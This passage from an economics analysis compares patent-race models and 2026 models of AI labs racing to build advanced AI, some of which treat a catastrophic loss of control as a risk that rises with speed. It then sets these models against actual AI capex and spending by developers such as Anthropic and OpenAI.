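With up-front costs, another rival lowers a lab's chance of winning but not its costs, so research becomes a worse investment. With running costs, a lab's incentive to spend depends on how much more it would gain by winning now than by staying in the race. Staying in a two-lab race is worth $271 billion to each lab, so an immediate win would gain it another $729 billion. In a five-lab race, staying in is worth only $105 billion, so an immediate win would gain it another $895 billion.

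The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Vickers reports Jennifer Reinganum's observation that a firm may spend more each year but less in total, because the race is shorter. The same happens here, where expected total spending per lab under running costs falls from $182 billion with two labs to $90 billion with five.

AI developers have both up-front and running costs, since they build data centres in advance and pay researchers by the month. Vickers sketches a model with both equipment and staff, in which adding a rival could raise or lower spending on them. But a lab that loses a race can still use its data centre to serve customers, or rent it out, so much of what looks like an up-front cost is partly recoverable. Running costs are therefore the better approximation for AI, at least while demand for computing stays strong.

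A model can also determine the number of labs. Suppose that joining the race costs $100 billion, on top of the running costs. Five labs will join, since each expects $105 billion from racing before the entry cost, and a sixth would cut that to $87 billion. The planner would open only two. After entry costs, the planner's two labs produce a total net value of $410 billion, while the five rivals produce $23 billion. Loury showed that free entry can bring in too many firms, and the result also holds in Lee and Wilde's version. In this example, excess entry reduces net value far more than overspending by a fixed number of labs does, but it makes the arrival date earlier.

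### Second prizes, shared luck and limited money

In the basic model, coming second is worth nothing. That is a strong assumption for AI, where several developers sell similar systems. Suppose instead that two labs divide the full value between them, with W for the winner and L for the runner-up. Their condition becomes:

3h² + (2r − a²(W − L))h − a²rW = 0

If the runner-up gets a quarter of the value, the expected wait rises from 3.4 to 5.6 years. If it gets about 30%, the labs match the planner's pace. If they split the value equally, the wait is 11.5 years, because each lab would be content to let the other do the work. Half the value would have to go to customers to slow the labs to the planner's pace. Value that goes to a rival discourages research more because it rewards losing as well as making a win less valuable.

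The model also assumes that each lab's luck is independent of the others', which is why the planner benefits so much from a second lab. If every lab were scaling up the same kind of system, they would probably succeed or fail together, and a second lab would mostly duplicate the first. Vickers finds that as the firms' uncertainties become more closely linked, fewer firms stay active, and the rest try harder only under some conditions. Dasgupta and Stiglitz add that rivals may choose research that is too safe, which would make this problem worse.

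Finally, the model assumes each lab can raise as much money as it wants for years before earning anything. If investors would provide only $20 billion a year, each of the two rivals would spend that much at any captured share above 59%. The wait would then be 5.6 years, and small changes in expected profits would have no effect. A chip shortage would act similarly, but each lab's orders would also raise its rival's costs. The model leaves that out too, so it overstates how much the extra spending shortens the wait.

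### Races with several stages

The model so far covers the wait for one breakthrough. A lab that has been working for nine years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday, so nobody is ever ahead, and spending stays constant until somebody wins. In Reinganum's version spending rises over time, but Vickers traces this to the assumptions that firms discount their costs but not the prize and that the race has a final date. Without those assumptions, he gets constant spending again. The model therefore gives an arrival date but not a takeoff duration.

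Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, argue that such models aren't really races. In their model, firms accumulate progress, and whether a follower keeps going depends on whether it could overtake the leader. If it can't, and two firms can't both make money, even a tiny head start for the leader drives it out. If research comes in stages, a lucky follower can jump ahead, so both may compete until one has a clear lead. Harris and Vickers (1985) found in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* that when luck plays no part, the winner often acts as though it had no rivals.

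*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) combines luck with strategy. In its main model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. Vickers's thesis has an early version, a tug-of-war that a firm wins by getting a set number of stages ahead. In that version, a firm that is one, two or three stages ahead makes two, four or eight times its rival's effort.

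He also solves a more realistic race, in which the first firm to finish three stages wins. The table rescales his results to the worked example, with every stage as hard as the single breakthrough, and adds a version with a 5% discount rate. In each row, the leader has one stage left.

| Position of the rival | Combined yearly spending, 5% discount rate | Combined yearly spending, no discounting |
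|---|---|---|
| Level with the leader | $106 billion | $89 billion |
| One stage behind | $36 billion | $21 billion |
| Two stages behind | $25 billion | $3 billion |
| No rival | $25 billion | Close to zero |

A follower two stages behind has so little chance of winning that it almost stops spending. The leader then faces almost no competition, so it continues at the pace of a lone lab if it discounts the future and has little reason to hurry otherwise. *Dynamic Contests and the Discouragement Effect* (Konrad, 2012) finds the same pattern in several kinds of contest and uses it to explain why competitors together often spend far less than the prize is worth.

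However, combined spending can rise when one lab pulls ahead. In a two-stage race with a 5% discount rate, it rises from $22 billion a year to $36 billion when one lab finishes the first stage, because the leader is now close to the prize. Without discounting, it falls from $26 billion to $21 billion. Grossman and Shapiro prove that the leader outspends the follower and that both speed up if the follower draws level. Their responses when a lead first opens up depend on the parameter values, but in most of Grossman and Shapiro's simulations the leader speeds up and the follower slows down or quits.

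Laboratory experiments support only part of this. In Kassab and Xie (2025), *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players made the most effort on average when tied. But Zizzo's test of the 1987 theory, *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, found that leaders did not invest more than followers fairly close behind, and that the race did not turn into a near-monopoly as the gap widened. If company executives behave like those players, a clear lead would reduce spending less than the theory predicts.

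Stages also let us model labs learning from each other. Suppose a race has two stages and a rival can copy the first-stage result as soon as it appears. Neither lab can then get ahead. The contest disappears in Gan's model for the same reason when every lab publishes its findings at once, but here the labs still have a final stage to win. The planner in the table shares the first result between its two labs, and in the race between rivals, the winner receives the full value of the prize.

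| | Wait for the first stage | Wait from first to second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 8.8 years | 6.4 years | 15.2 years |
| Rivals who keep their results secret | 7.5 years | 7.4 years | 14.9 years |
| Rivals who copy at once | 17.2 years | 3.4 years | 20.7 years |

When copying is easy, labs have little reason to pay for the first stage, since a lab that waits gets the result for free. Once one lab finishes it, both are level with one stage to go, which is when rivals spend the most. If the first stage stands for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and the second for AI that can do all of them, easy copying delays the arrival date by about six years and cuts takeoff duration by more than half. The delay would be smaller if labs earned revenue from the first stage, as AI developers do. A lower captured share would lengthen the final stage, to 6.5 years at a share of 50%,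 about the same as under the planner.

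## Models of competing AI developers from 2026

In the older race models, a breakthrough harms nobody and research gets no easier as labs make progress. Several papers from 2026 drop one or both of these assumptions. In Gan's model, the most detailed of them, AI speeds up its own development, labs divide their chips between research and serving customers, and a catastrophe caused by one lab would destroy every lab's value.

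### Three labs in a takeoff period

Gan defines the takeoff period as the time between an AI system that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This interval differs from takeoff duration, so the two lengths can't be compared directly.

Each of three labs has its own chips, whose total computing power doubles every six months. A lab gives 5% of that power to safety research, chooses a share x for capability research, and serves customers with the rest. It picks x once and keeps it for the whole period. Capability starts at 0, ends at 1 and grows as follows:

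growth in capability = research productivity × (x × computing power)^0.5

Productivity rises tenfold over the period because better AI helps more with the research. If x is 50%, the period lasts 18 months, and the second half of the capability scale takes only the last three. For any other share, Gan's equations give:

2^(months / 12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50% / x)

Halving the share to 25% adds only four months, because a slower lab reaches each stage with more chips.

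The danger is a catastrophic loss of control over AI. Its hazard, or monthly rate, rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. Gan takes the 18 months, and a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He treats both figures as a scenario, not as estimates. Most of the danger comes at the very end. In his companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the hazard at full speed climbs from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, and a month at the final rate would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe.

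Each lab maximises:

payoff = chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (B + prize × chance of winning)

A lab is worth B if it survives without winning, and the prize for commercial leadership is three times B. The discount rate is 0.25% a month. A lab's chance of winning depends on how early it arrives relative to the others, but unlike in a patent race, arriving first doesn't guarantee a win. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three arrive together.

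### What one month of delay is worth

Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, which determines the probability of catastrophe. Gan uses "the value of a month" to mean how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard. In his calibration, this value is high when labs rush and falls as they slow down.

A lab that takes a month longer than its rivals loses 0.25% of its payoff to discounting. Its chance of winning also falls by about 1.7 percentage points, and since the prize is worth one and a half times the lab's expected payoff, it loses another 2.5%. The delay makes AI development safer, but the lab's own research creates only a third of the industry's hazard, so the lab gets only a third of the full safety value of a month. It will accept the delay only if that third is worth at least 2.75% of its payoff, which requires the full value to be at least 8.3%.

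With N labs, a discount rate r, a contest sensitivity κ of 0.075 and a prize that makes up a share π (one half) of the industry's value, the condition for an equilibrium among rivals is:

value of a month = r + (N − 1) × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

= 0.25% for discounting + 0.50% for the shared hazard + 7.5% for the contest

If all three labs had to use the same share and chose it together, they would take the whole hazard into account, and a common delay would not change any lab's chance of winning. Discounting would then be the only reason not to delay, so they would slow down until the value of a month fell to 0.25%. Competing labs stop slowing down when that value is still 33 times as high.

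The middle term is an externality, a cost that falls on others, so a lab leaves it out of its decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same problem as a market failure and adds that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

The contest term is much larger, but it is a residual. Gan assumes that rivals put 50% of their computing power into research, then chooses the contest sensitivity that makes this an equilibrium. Discounting and the shared hazard account for 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3%, and the contest term is the remaining 7.5%. That figure is how strong the contest must be if the scenario is right, not a measurement of how strongly actual labs compete.

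### How much faster the rivals go

| Who chooses the research share | Research share | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rivals | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Rivals who each count all the hazard they create | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Rivals whose chance of the prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs that agree on one share | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The 37-month figure comes from the formula for the length of the takeoff period, and the other figures are Gan's. Competing labs get through the period almost four times as fast as labs that coordinate. If nobody would accept a delay of more than a year, the best common share would be 7.7%, which would give a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

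The contest accounts for most of the 51-month difference. Removing it first adds 37 months, and removing it after the externality adds 32. The order matters much more for the gap in catastrophe probability, which is Gan's own measure. The contest explains 91% of that gap in one order and 39% in the other. The two effects multiply each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times the weight to everything it gains by hurrying, including better odds of winning the prize.

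If takeoff were less dangerous, the contest would explain less of the rivals' choice. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, coordinating labs would take about 48 months, and the contest would account for about half the 30-month gap or slightly less, depending on the order. Below about 12%, discounting and the shared hazard would push labs past a 50% research share even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%, though those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff. Someone who finds them plausible has little reason to accept Gan's estimate of the contest's effect.

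The speed of the race also depends on the contest sensitivity and the number of labs. Halving the sensitivity lengthens the period from 18 months to 29, while doubling it raises research to its 95% ceiling and shortens the period to 14.6 months. With two labs the period is 28 months, and with four or five labs research reaches the ceiling. This effect of adding labs depends on holding the industry's total hazard fixed. If each lab adds its own hazard instead, the value of a month at which labs stop slowing is highest with three labs, and Gan's formula gives 7.5% for both two labs and five.

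Competition also widens the gap between fast and slow takeoffs. Gan varies how long the period would last at a 50% research share, holding the contest sensitivity fixed. Competition shortens a 9-month period to 7 months and lengthens a 36-month period to 39. The danger per month is higher in a short takeoff, so a lab that hurries also spends less time exposed to it, and delay removes less of the total danger.

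### What a planner's best speed depends on

Labs that agree on a common share maximise their own combined payoff. Gan points out that this isn't a social optimum, since that payoff leaves out what customers gain from better AI and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

How quickly coordinating labs finish depends heavily on their objective. With no hazard in the model, they would care only about discounting, put 95% of their computing power into research and finish in 14.6 months. With the hazard included, the same labs would take 69 months using the same technology. GATE's planner ignores catastrophe, so like the labs in the no-hazard case, it has no reason to slow down to avoid one.

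A rough calculation suggests that if the model included that risk, GATE's planner would accept a month's delay in full automation if it cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points. The calculation assumes that full automation raises consumption tenfold, which adds 1.43 units of utility a year on GATE's scale. A month's delay would then reduce utility by 0.12 units, and losing the gain for ever would reduce it by about 30 units at GATE's default discount rate.

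That is a very lenient view of catastrophe, because it treats dying as no worse than staying at today's level of consumption. GATE's scale gives today's consumption a utility of zero, which matters only when death is a possible outcome. If we assume, for illustration, that a year of life at today's consumption is worth five units more than no life, a catastrophe means a loss of about 135 units. The planner would then accept a month's delay to reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 0.09 points.

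| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Reduction from one month's delay at the rivals' pace (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 75% | 2.1 |
| 25% | 1.3 |
| 5% | 0.3 |

These reductions follow from the values Gan assigns to a month. A planner who values life at five units would slow down in all three cases, and one who counts only the lost growth would slow down in the first two. The claim that markets invest too little in AI comes from comparing them with a planner who ignores catastrophe, so markets can turn out to invest too much once the planner counts it. The one-sector market in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* can also build too much AI capacity.

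Delay helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. When Gan sets the productivity of safety research to zero, each extra month prolongs exposure to the danger without reducing it, and neither competing nor coordinating labs slow down. His model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If it continued afterwards, the case for delay would depend on whether the safety knowledge gained during the delay still helped.

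### Moving resources and adding resources

In Gan's model, labs decide only how to divide their chips between customers and research. Total investment is set outside the model, so competition can move computing power from customers to research but can't change how many chips the labs buy.

This makes the slow path look cheaper than it would be. Over the 69 months in which labs coordinate, their computing power grows about 2,900-fold. If chip performance per dollar kept improving at its recent rate, spending on chips would have to grow almost 300-fold. The world spent about $200 billion on chips in 2024, so spending would reach more than half of today's world output. AI might improve chips faster than this, but companies that had agreed to hold back their best technology might order fewer chips.

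Raising total investment can increase research compute much more than reallocating existing chips can. Raising the research share from 50% to 95% increases research compute by 0.28 orders of magnitude, about as much as training budgets have recently grown in half a year. This shortens the period from 18 months to 14.6. With ten times as many chips and the share still at 50%, the same formula gives 8 months.

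A lab that devoted 95% of its chips to research and the rest to safety would also have no customers. In Gan's model this doesn't lower the lab's payoff, because the payoff excludes revenue. An actual lab would lose money that it needs for its next data centre, so racing hard could slow the growth of its computing power. The omission of revenue also explains why, when Gan requires every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, rivals also raise their research share from 50% to 75% and leave nothing for customers. The risk falls to 54%, but the takeoff period shortens to about 16 months.

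*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Resources devoted to speed improve a firm's chance of getting there first, while resources devoted to safety lower the chance that AGI ends in disaster. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

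Suppose two firms share $100 billion and spend half of it on speed. If the industry splits into five firms that spend 80% on speed, the speed budget rises from $50 billion to $80 billion, but total investment is still $100 billion. In Gan's experiment, by contrast, a fourth lab brings its own chips, so the industry's computing power rises by a third. Breaking up an existing company would resemble the five-firm example, and a new entrant with new investors would resemble Gan's experiment.

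In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on danger depends on the size of the market. With few competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Firms expect to benefit from AGI on average only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. The model takes firms' resources as given, so it doesn't determine how much investors would provide.

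### When rivals can respond to each other

According to UChicago Harris, a company that credibly commits to going more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of his three labs cuts its research share to the coordinated level of 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. They would finish in about 20 months, only two months later than in a full race, and the risk of catastrophe would fall to 57%. If one of the three labs makes a smaller cut, its rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times B and speed up if it is less. Gan's calibration sets the prize at exactly three times B.

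In Gan's model, each lab chooses one share for the whole period, so it can't reward restraint or punish a breach. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms observe each other's progress and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, advances at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

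A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but both firms gain if they advance together. Suppose their profits would grow 20% a year if both raced, and 10% a year if both kept pace with a safety threshold moving at half their top speed. Both would be better off keeping to the threshold if the risk of disaster were equivalent to a constant hazard above 10% a year, because that would outweigh the extra growth from racing.

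That doesn't guarantee restraint, since each firm might still race if it expected the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, restraint is the only one when it is high, and either is possible in between. These results cover strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. In the intermediate range, two otherwise identical industries could move at very different speeds because their managers had different expectations. A takeoff model based on this game would need a further assumption about whether firms race or hold back in that range.

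Faster safety research, a greater hazard and more patient firms make restraint more likely. Secrecy makes it less likely, because if rivals see a firm's new capabilities only when it deploys them, the firm can build a larger lead before anyone reacts.

In this model, development costs nothing and has a fixed maximum speed. Competition can therefore prevent a slowdown, but it can't increase spending or speed up development past that maximum.

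### When competition weakens the incentive to improve AI

A developer that expects a price war has less to gain from better AI. In *Power Couple*, Gui and Dai (2026) study this effect by extending a model of AI and renewable energy. Two developers first choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. More capable systems use more electricity. Customers differ in how much they value capability, and each buys from one developer or from neither.

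The table shows revenues calculated from Gui and Dai's price formulas. A developer with no competitor and a system as good as the leader's would earn 100.

| Follower's system, as a share of the leader's value to a customer | Leader's revenue | Follower's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No follower | 100 | – |
| 25% | 85 | 5 |
| 50% | 65 | 8 |
| 90% | 17 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Revenue falls sharply as the systems become more alike, because customers then choose mainly on price. The follower never earns more than about 8% of what a monopolist would. If that doesn't cover its electricity costs, it doesn't enter, so a thin market supports only one developer.

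Gui and Dai argue that competition makes revenue respond less to capability, so developers become more sensitive to the cost of electricity and may scale up less. Their formulas imply that this effect differs between the leader and the follower. Suppose the follower's system is worth half as much as the leader's, and one developer improves its own system by 1% of the leader's value. If the follower makes this improvement, it gains only 5% as much revenue as a monopolist would. If the leader makes it, it gains 12% more than a monopolist would, because widening the gap also reduces price competition. Competition can therefore discourage the follower from improving its system while giving the leader slightly more reason to improve. Takeoff speed depends mostly on the leading system, so Gui and Dai's argument is weaker evidence for a slower takeoff than it first appears.

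The numerical results fit that reading. In markets of intermediate size, at least one of the two developers limits itself to what renewable power can support, while in a large market both push to the frontier. In one of the paper's calibrated cases, this happens once customers value a frontier system at more than $170.5 billion. Gui and Dai consider that plausible because US investment in AI reached about $286 billion in 2025, although investment does not measure what customers will pay.

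The price war in this model is probably too severe. Real AI systems with similar overall capability differ in their strengths and in the products built around them, so two equal developers would still earn something. The model also covers only one period and leaves out any reward for arriving first, which is the main reason to hurry in Gan's model. It describes a market where developers can catch up cheaply and customers switch easily, so a head start doesn't have the lasting value it has in Gan's.

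### What each model lets firms choose

Few of these models let competition change total investment. One that does is in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026). Developers choose how much to invest and how to divide it among capabilities such as maths and coding, in order to win head-to-head comparisons. If they are identical, the equilibrium condition doesn't depend on the number of rivals, so each developer invests the same amount however many there are, and total investment rises with every entrant. This result depends on the assumed reward, under which identical developers each win half their comparisons regardless of how many compete. Raman and colleagues use the model to study whether competition makes AI systems more alike, and don't estimate how competition affects the speed of progress.

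| Model | What each firm chooses | Can firms raise total investment? | Effect of competition on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | One constant share of its computing power for research | No, computing power grows at a fixed rate | Faster than a common rule |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to split its resources between speed and safety | No, resources are given | Faster with more firms |
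| Fudenberg and Koh | Its speed at every moment, up to a fixed maximum | No, development has no cost | Racing at low hazard, restraint at high hazard, either in between |
| Gui and Dai | Capability, then price | Yes, through spending on electricity | Can slow at least one developer in a mid-sized market, with little effect in a large one |
| *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* | How much AI capacity to build | Yes | No race, but the market can build more or less than a planner would |
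| Raman and colleagues | Total investment and its division among capabilities | Yes | Not estimated |

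## Actual AI spending compared with the models

According to company accounts for 2025 and 2026, AI spending has grown much faster than Davidson assumed, but it is still a small fraction of what GATE's planner would choose.

### Counting each dollar once

The same dollar can appear in several companies' accounts. For example, Amazon buys chips for a data centre, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents them from Amazon. Amazon earns back its investment through the rent, so adding the rent to the purchase would count the chips twice.

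It is safer to count only spending by the owners of chips and data centres. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lasting assets, at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capex of the five companies ($ billion) | Growth | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 150 | −3% | – |
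| 2024 | 226 | 51% | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | 69% | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 98% | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 44% | 3.4% |

The developer xAI and four smaller companies that rent out AI chips spent another $38 billion in 2025. The table doesn't already include this spending, because the big companies record chip rent as a running cost, not capex.

The 98% is probably a little high, because the 2025 figures for Microsoft and Oracle cover financial years that ended by June. In *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Fitzgerald finds that the other four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

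Capex is an imperfect measure of AI investment because it includes assets unrelated to AI and can miss data centres that the companies lease from others (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*). Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, uses a narrower measure that counts US spending on computers above its 2015–2022 trend, plus data centre construction and networking equipment. By this measure, AI accounted for about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. The table's 2.4% is higher mainly because it includes what the companies build abroad and their ordinary business spending.

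Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that global AI capex will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product.

### What the developers pay

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so their spending on it measures their own use rather than worldwide investment. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Relative to the company's revenue, that spending fell from 200% to 55%.

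Anthropic's commitments are much larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) breaks down the total from the company's amended securities filing:

| Commitment | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| All purchases and leases | 895.4 |
| Share that falls before the end of 2030 | 447.5 |
| Share that Anthropic can cancel, or that depends on conditions | 213.8 |
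| Due in the 12 months after September 2026 | 69.8 |
| Further contracts without fixed amounts, not in the total | 150–175 |

The $895 billion includes payments due as late as 2045, and the companies that receive the money will spend much of it on chips that also appear in their own capex, so the total can't be treated as investment for 2026. The payments due within a year are about four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The company returned to an operating loss that quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

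AI companies' computing bills cover training, research experiments and running models for customers, and the largest training run is a small part of the total. By one estimate, OpenAI spent $400 million training GPT-4.5, about 6% of its $7 billion computing bill for 2024.

### How far each rule missed

GATE's planner invests 24% of GWP in AI in 2025. Capex at the six large companies and four smaller ones was about $420 billion, or 0.4% of GWP, even if all of it is counted as AI spending. GATE's figure is about 60 times as high. GATE also counts research budgets, which mostly fall outside capex, but adding the model's starting estimate of $105 billion for them only lowers the ratio to about 50. If world AI capex reached $1 trillion in 2026 and kept growing at 70% a year, it would match the planner's 2025 budget in about 2032.

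The gap is far smaller when measured in chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world installed 2.7 times as much new computing power in 2025 as in 2024, which is roughly twice as many chips after allowing for improvements in each chip. GATE's planner would have bought a little over four times as many chips as in 2024, even if it had spent its whole budget on them. GATE therefore overestimated the number of chips by a factor of about two, though the error would have been larger if its cost curve had been less steep.

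Davidson's model, by contrast, underestimated growth. In it, world spending on computation grows at a continuous rate of 22% a year after wake-up. The five companies' capex grew at continuous rates of 41% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and Fitzgerald's figure for late 2026 is equivalent to 61%. At Davidson's rate, the companies' capex would have grown from $150 billion in 2023 to $290 billion in 2026, well under half the forecast.

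It isn't clear that AI has reached the model's wake-up threshold of 6% of cognitive tasks. If it hasn't, the model's underestimate is worse, because growth in the model is slower before that point. But Davidson based the 22% partly on the whole chip industry, and spending on AI chips can outgrow the industry for a while as factories switch from making other chips. He also meant the estimate to exclude price rises. If prices had risen by 30% over the year, the 84% growth in late 2026 would shrink to about 42%, or 35% at a continuous rate. The 35% is still well above his estimate, but below the 40% that he said would surprise him.

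Davidson's other main spending assumption, about how fast the fraction going to the largest training run grows, has been more accurate. Training budgets have grown about 3.5-fold a year and total capex about 1.7-fold, so that fraction has roughly doubled each year. One of his two growth rates for it, 72%, implies the same.

Takeoff duration depends more on how much further the largest training run's fraction of the world's AI computing power can rise. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's largest run still took 6% of the company's share, it used less than 1% of the world total. Davidson's cap is 10%, so the fraction could grow a little more than tenfold. If it doubled every year, it would reach the cap in 2029 or 2030, and a takeoff that began later would have to rely on growth in total spending. This estimate is rough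 because it applies the 6% figure, which is from 2024, to 2025.

### Updating Davidson's inputs

In early 2025, a forecaster replaced some of the inputs to Davidson's model with newer data. The original inputs made effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's data at the time implied about 12-fold, because training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms were improving threefold. About half of the correction came from algorithms, so Davidson's spending assumptions were not the only problem.

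The forecaster also lowered the estimate of the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, assuming that the AI of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks.

| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement for full automation | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

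The first change is based on measured trends and moves the date by about six years. The second moves it further, but the evidence for it is much weaker because nobody had measured the 2.5%. The forecaster tried alternatives to that figure, along with different paths for spending and algorithms, and got dates from 2026 to 2035.

The update kept Davidson's growth rate for total chip spending, on the grounds that the boom had not yet expanded chip production much. That choice looks out of date now that capex is growing at 70% a year or more. The growth rate is Davidson's largest error about spending but not his most important one, since takeoff came only about four months sooner when the forecaster raised growth after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year.

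The latest trends in training budgets, chips and algorithms imply growth of about 31-fold a year. The table shows how long it would take to cross Davidson's gap of 4 orders of magnitude at each estimated growth rate, if the rate stayed constant and automation didn't speed it up.

| Growth in effective compute | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year (original inputs) | 10 |
| 12-fold a year (2025 update) | 3.7 |
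| 31-fold a year (latest trends) | 2.7 |

Most of the change since the update comes from a higher estimate for algorithms, which has gone from threefold to about sixfold a year.

### Chip scarcity and limits on finance

A shortage of chips is one reason companies spend less than GATE's planner does. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, after decades in which computing got steadily cheaper. Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion in October because suppliers delivered capacity late. Soto and colleagues also identify high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, as a growing constraint. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate its production.

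In 2025, by contrast, most of the extra money seems to have bought more computing power. Capex rose by 69% while new computing power rose by 170%, a bigger difference than better chips alone would explain.

But a shortage can't account for most of GATE's error. Chips are also scarce in the model, and the planner pays about 30 times as much per chip. If real companies were as willing to pay, they would bid against each other until prices rose far more than 30%. Posted prices may understate the shortage, because suppliers often ration chips through waiting lists and long contracts, but probably not by that much. Actual buyers are less willing than the planner to pay for speed.

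Companies also have less money than GATE's planner, which can draw on the whole world's output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five big companies' capex would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. Investors have become more nervous about smaller owners of data centres, and shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN each fell by over 30% in October. The leading developers are in a better position. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it.

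Limits on financing partly reflect lenders' doubts about full automation. If lenders were as certain as GATE's planner that it was coming, and expected to share in the proceeds, they would be willing to lend much more.

Both limits will matter more if developers keep growing faster than the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world total triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling every year after that would require capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks such spending is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

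### Which explanations fit the data

Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why actual investment is much lower than in GATE, but admit they can't identify the main one. The spending data help evaluate some of these reasons.

Uncertainty about AI's potential almost certainly explains part of the gap between actual spending and GATE's projections. Real companies, unlike GATE's planner, revise their plans as news arrives. The four companies in Fitzgerald's figures raised their spending forecasts for 2026 from about $640 billion in January to over $720 billion in July. Anthropic can cancel or avoid nearly a quarter of its commitments, an option that is valuable only to a company unsure whether it will need the capacity. This evidence doesn't show how much uncertainty lowers spending. Potlogea and Ho also mention conformism and a bias towards expecting normal conditions, which could produce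 the same gradual response.

Some evidence suggests that developers capture only part of the value they create. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A company that pays to reach a new level can therefore charge a high price for it only briefly, and customers get much of the later benefit. But running costs have fallen too, so calculating the share that developers capture requires knowing what the service was worth to customers, not just its price.

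Potlogea and Ho's other suggestions are expected regulation, high taxes on AI profits and the unknown cost of robots for physical work. Spending totals can't separate these because all three make AI less profitable. Comparing countries with different laws might show the effect of regulation, and comparing investment in office software with investment in robots might show the effect of robot costs. They also accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see, such as its lack of any limit on finance.

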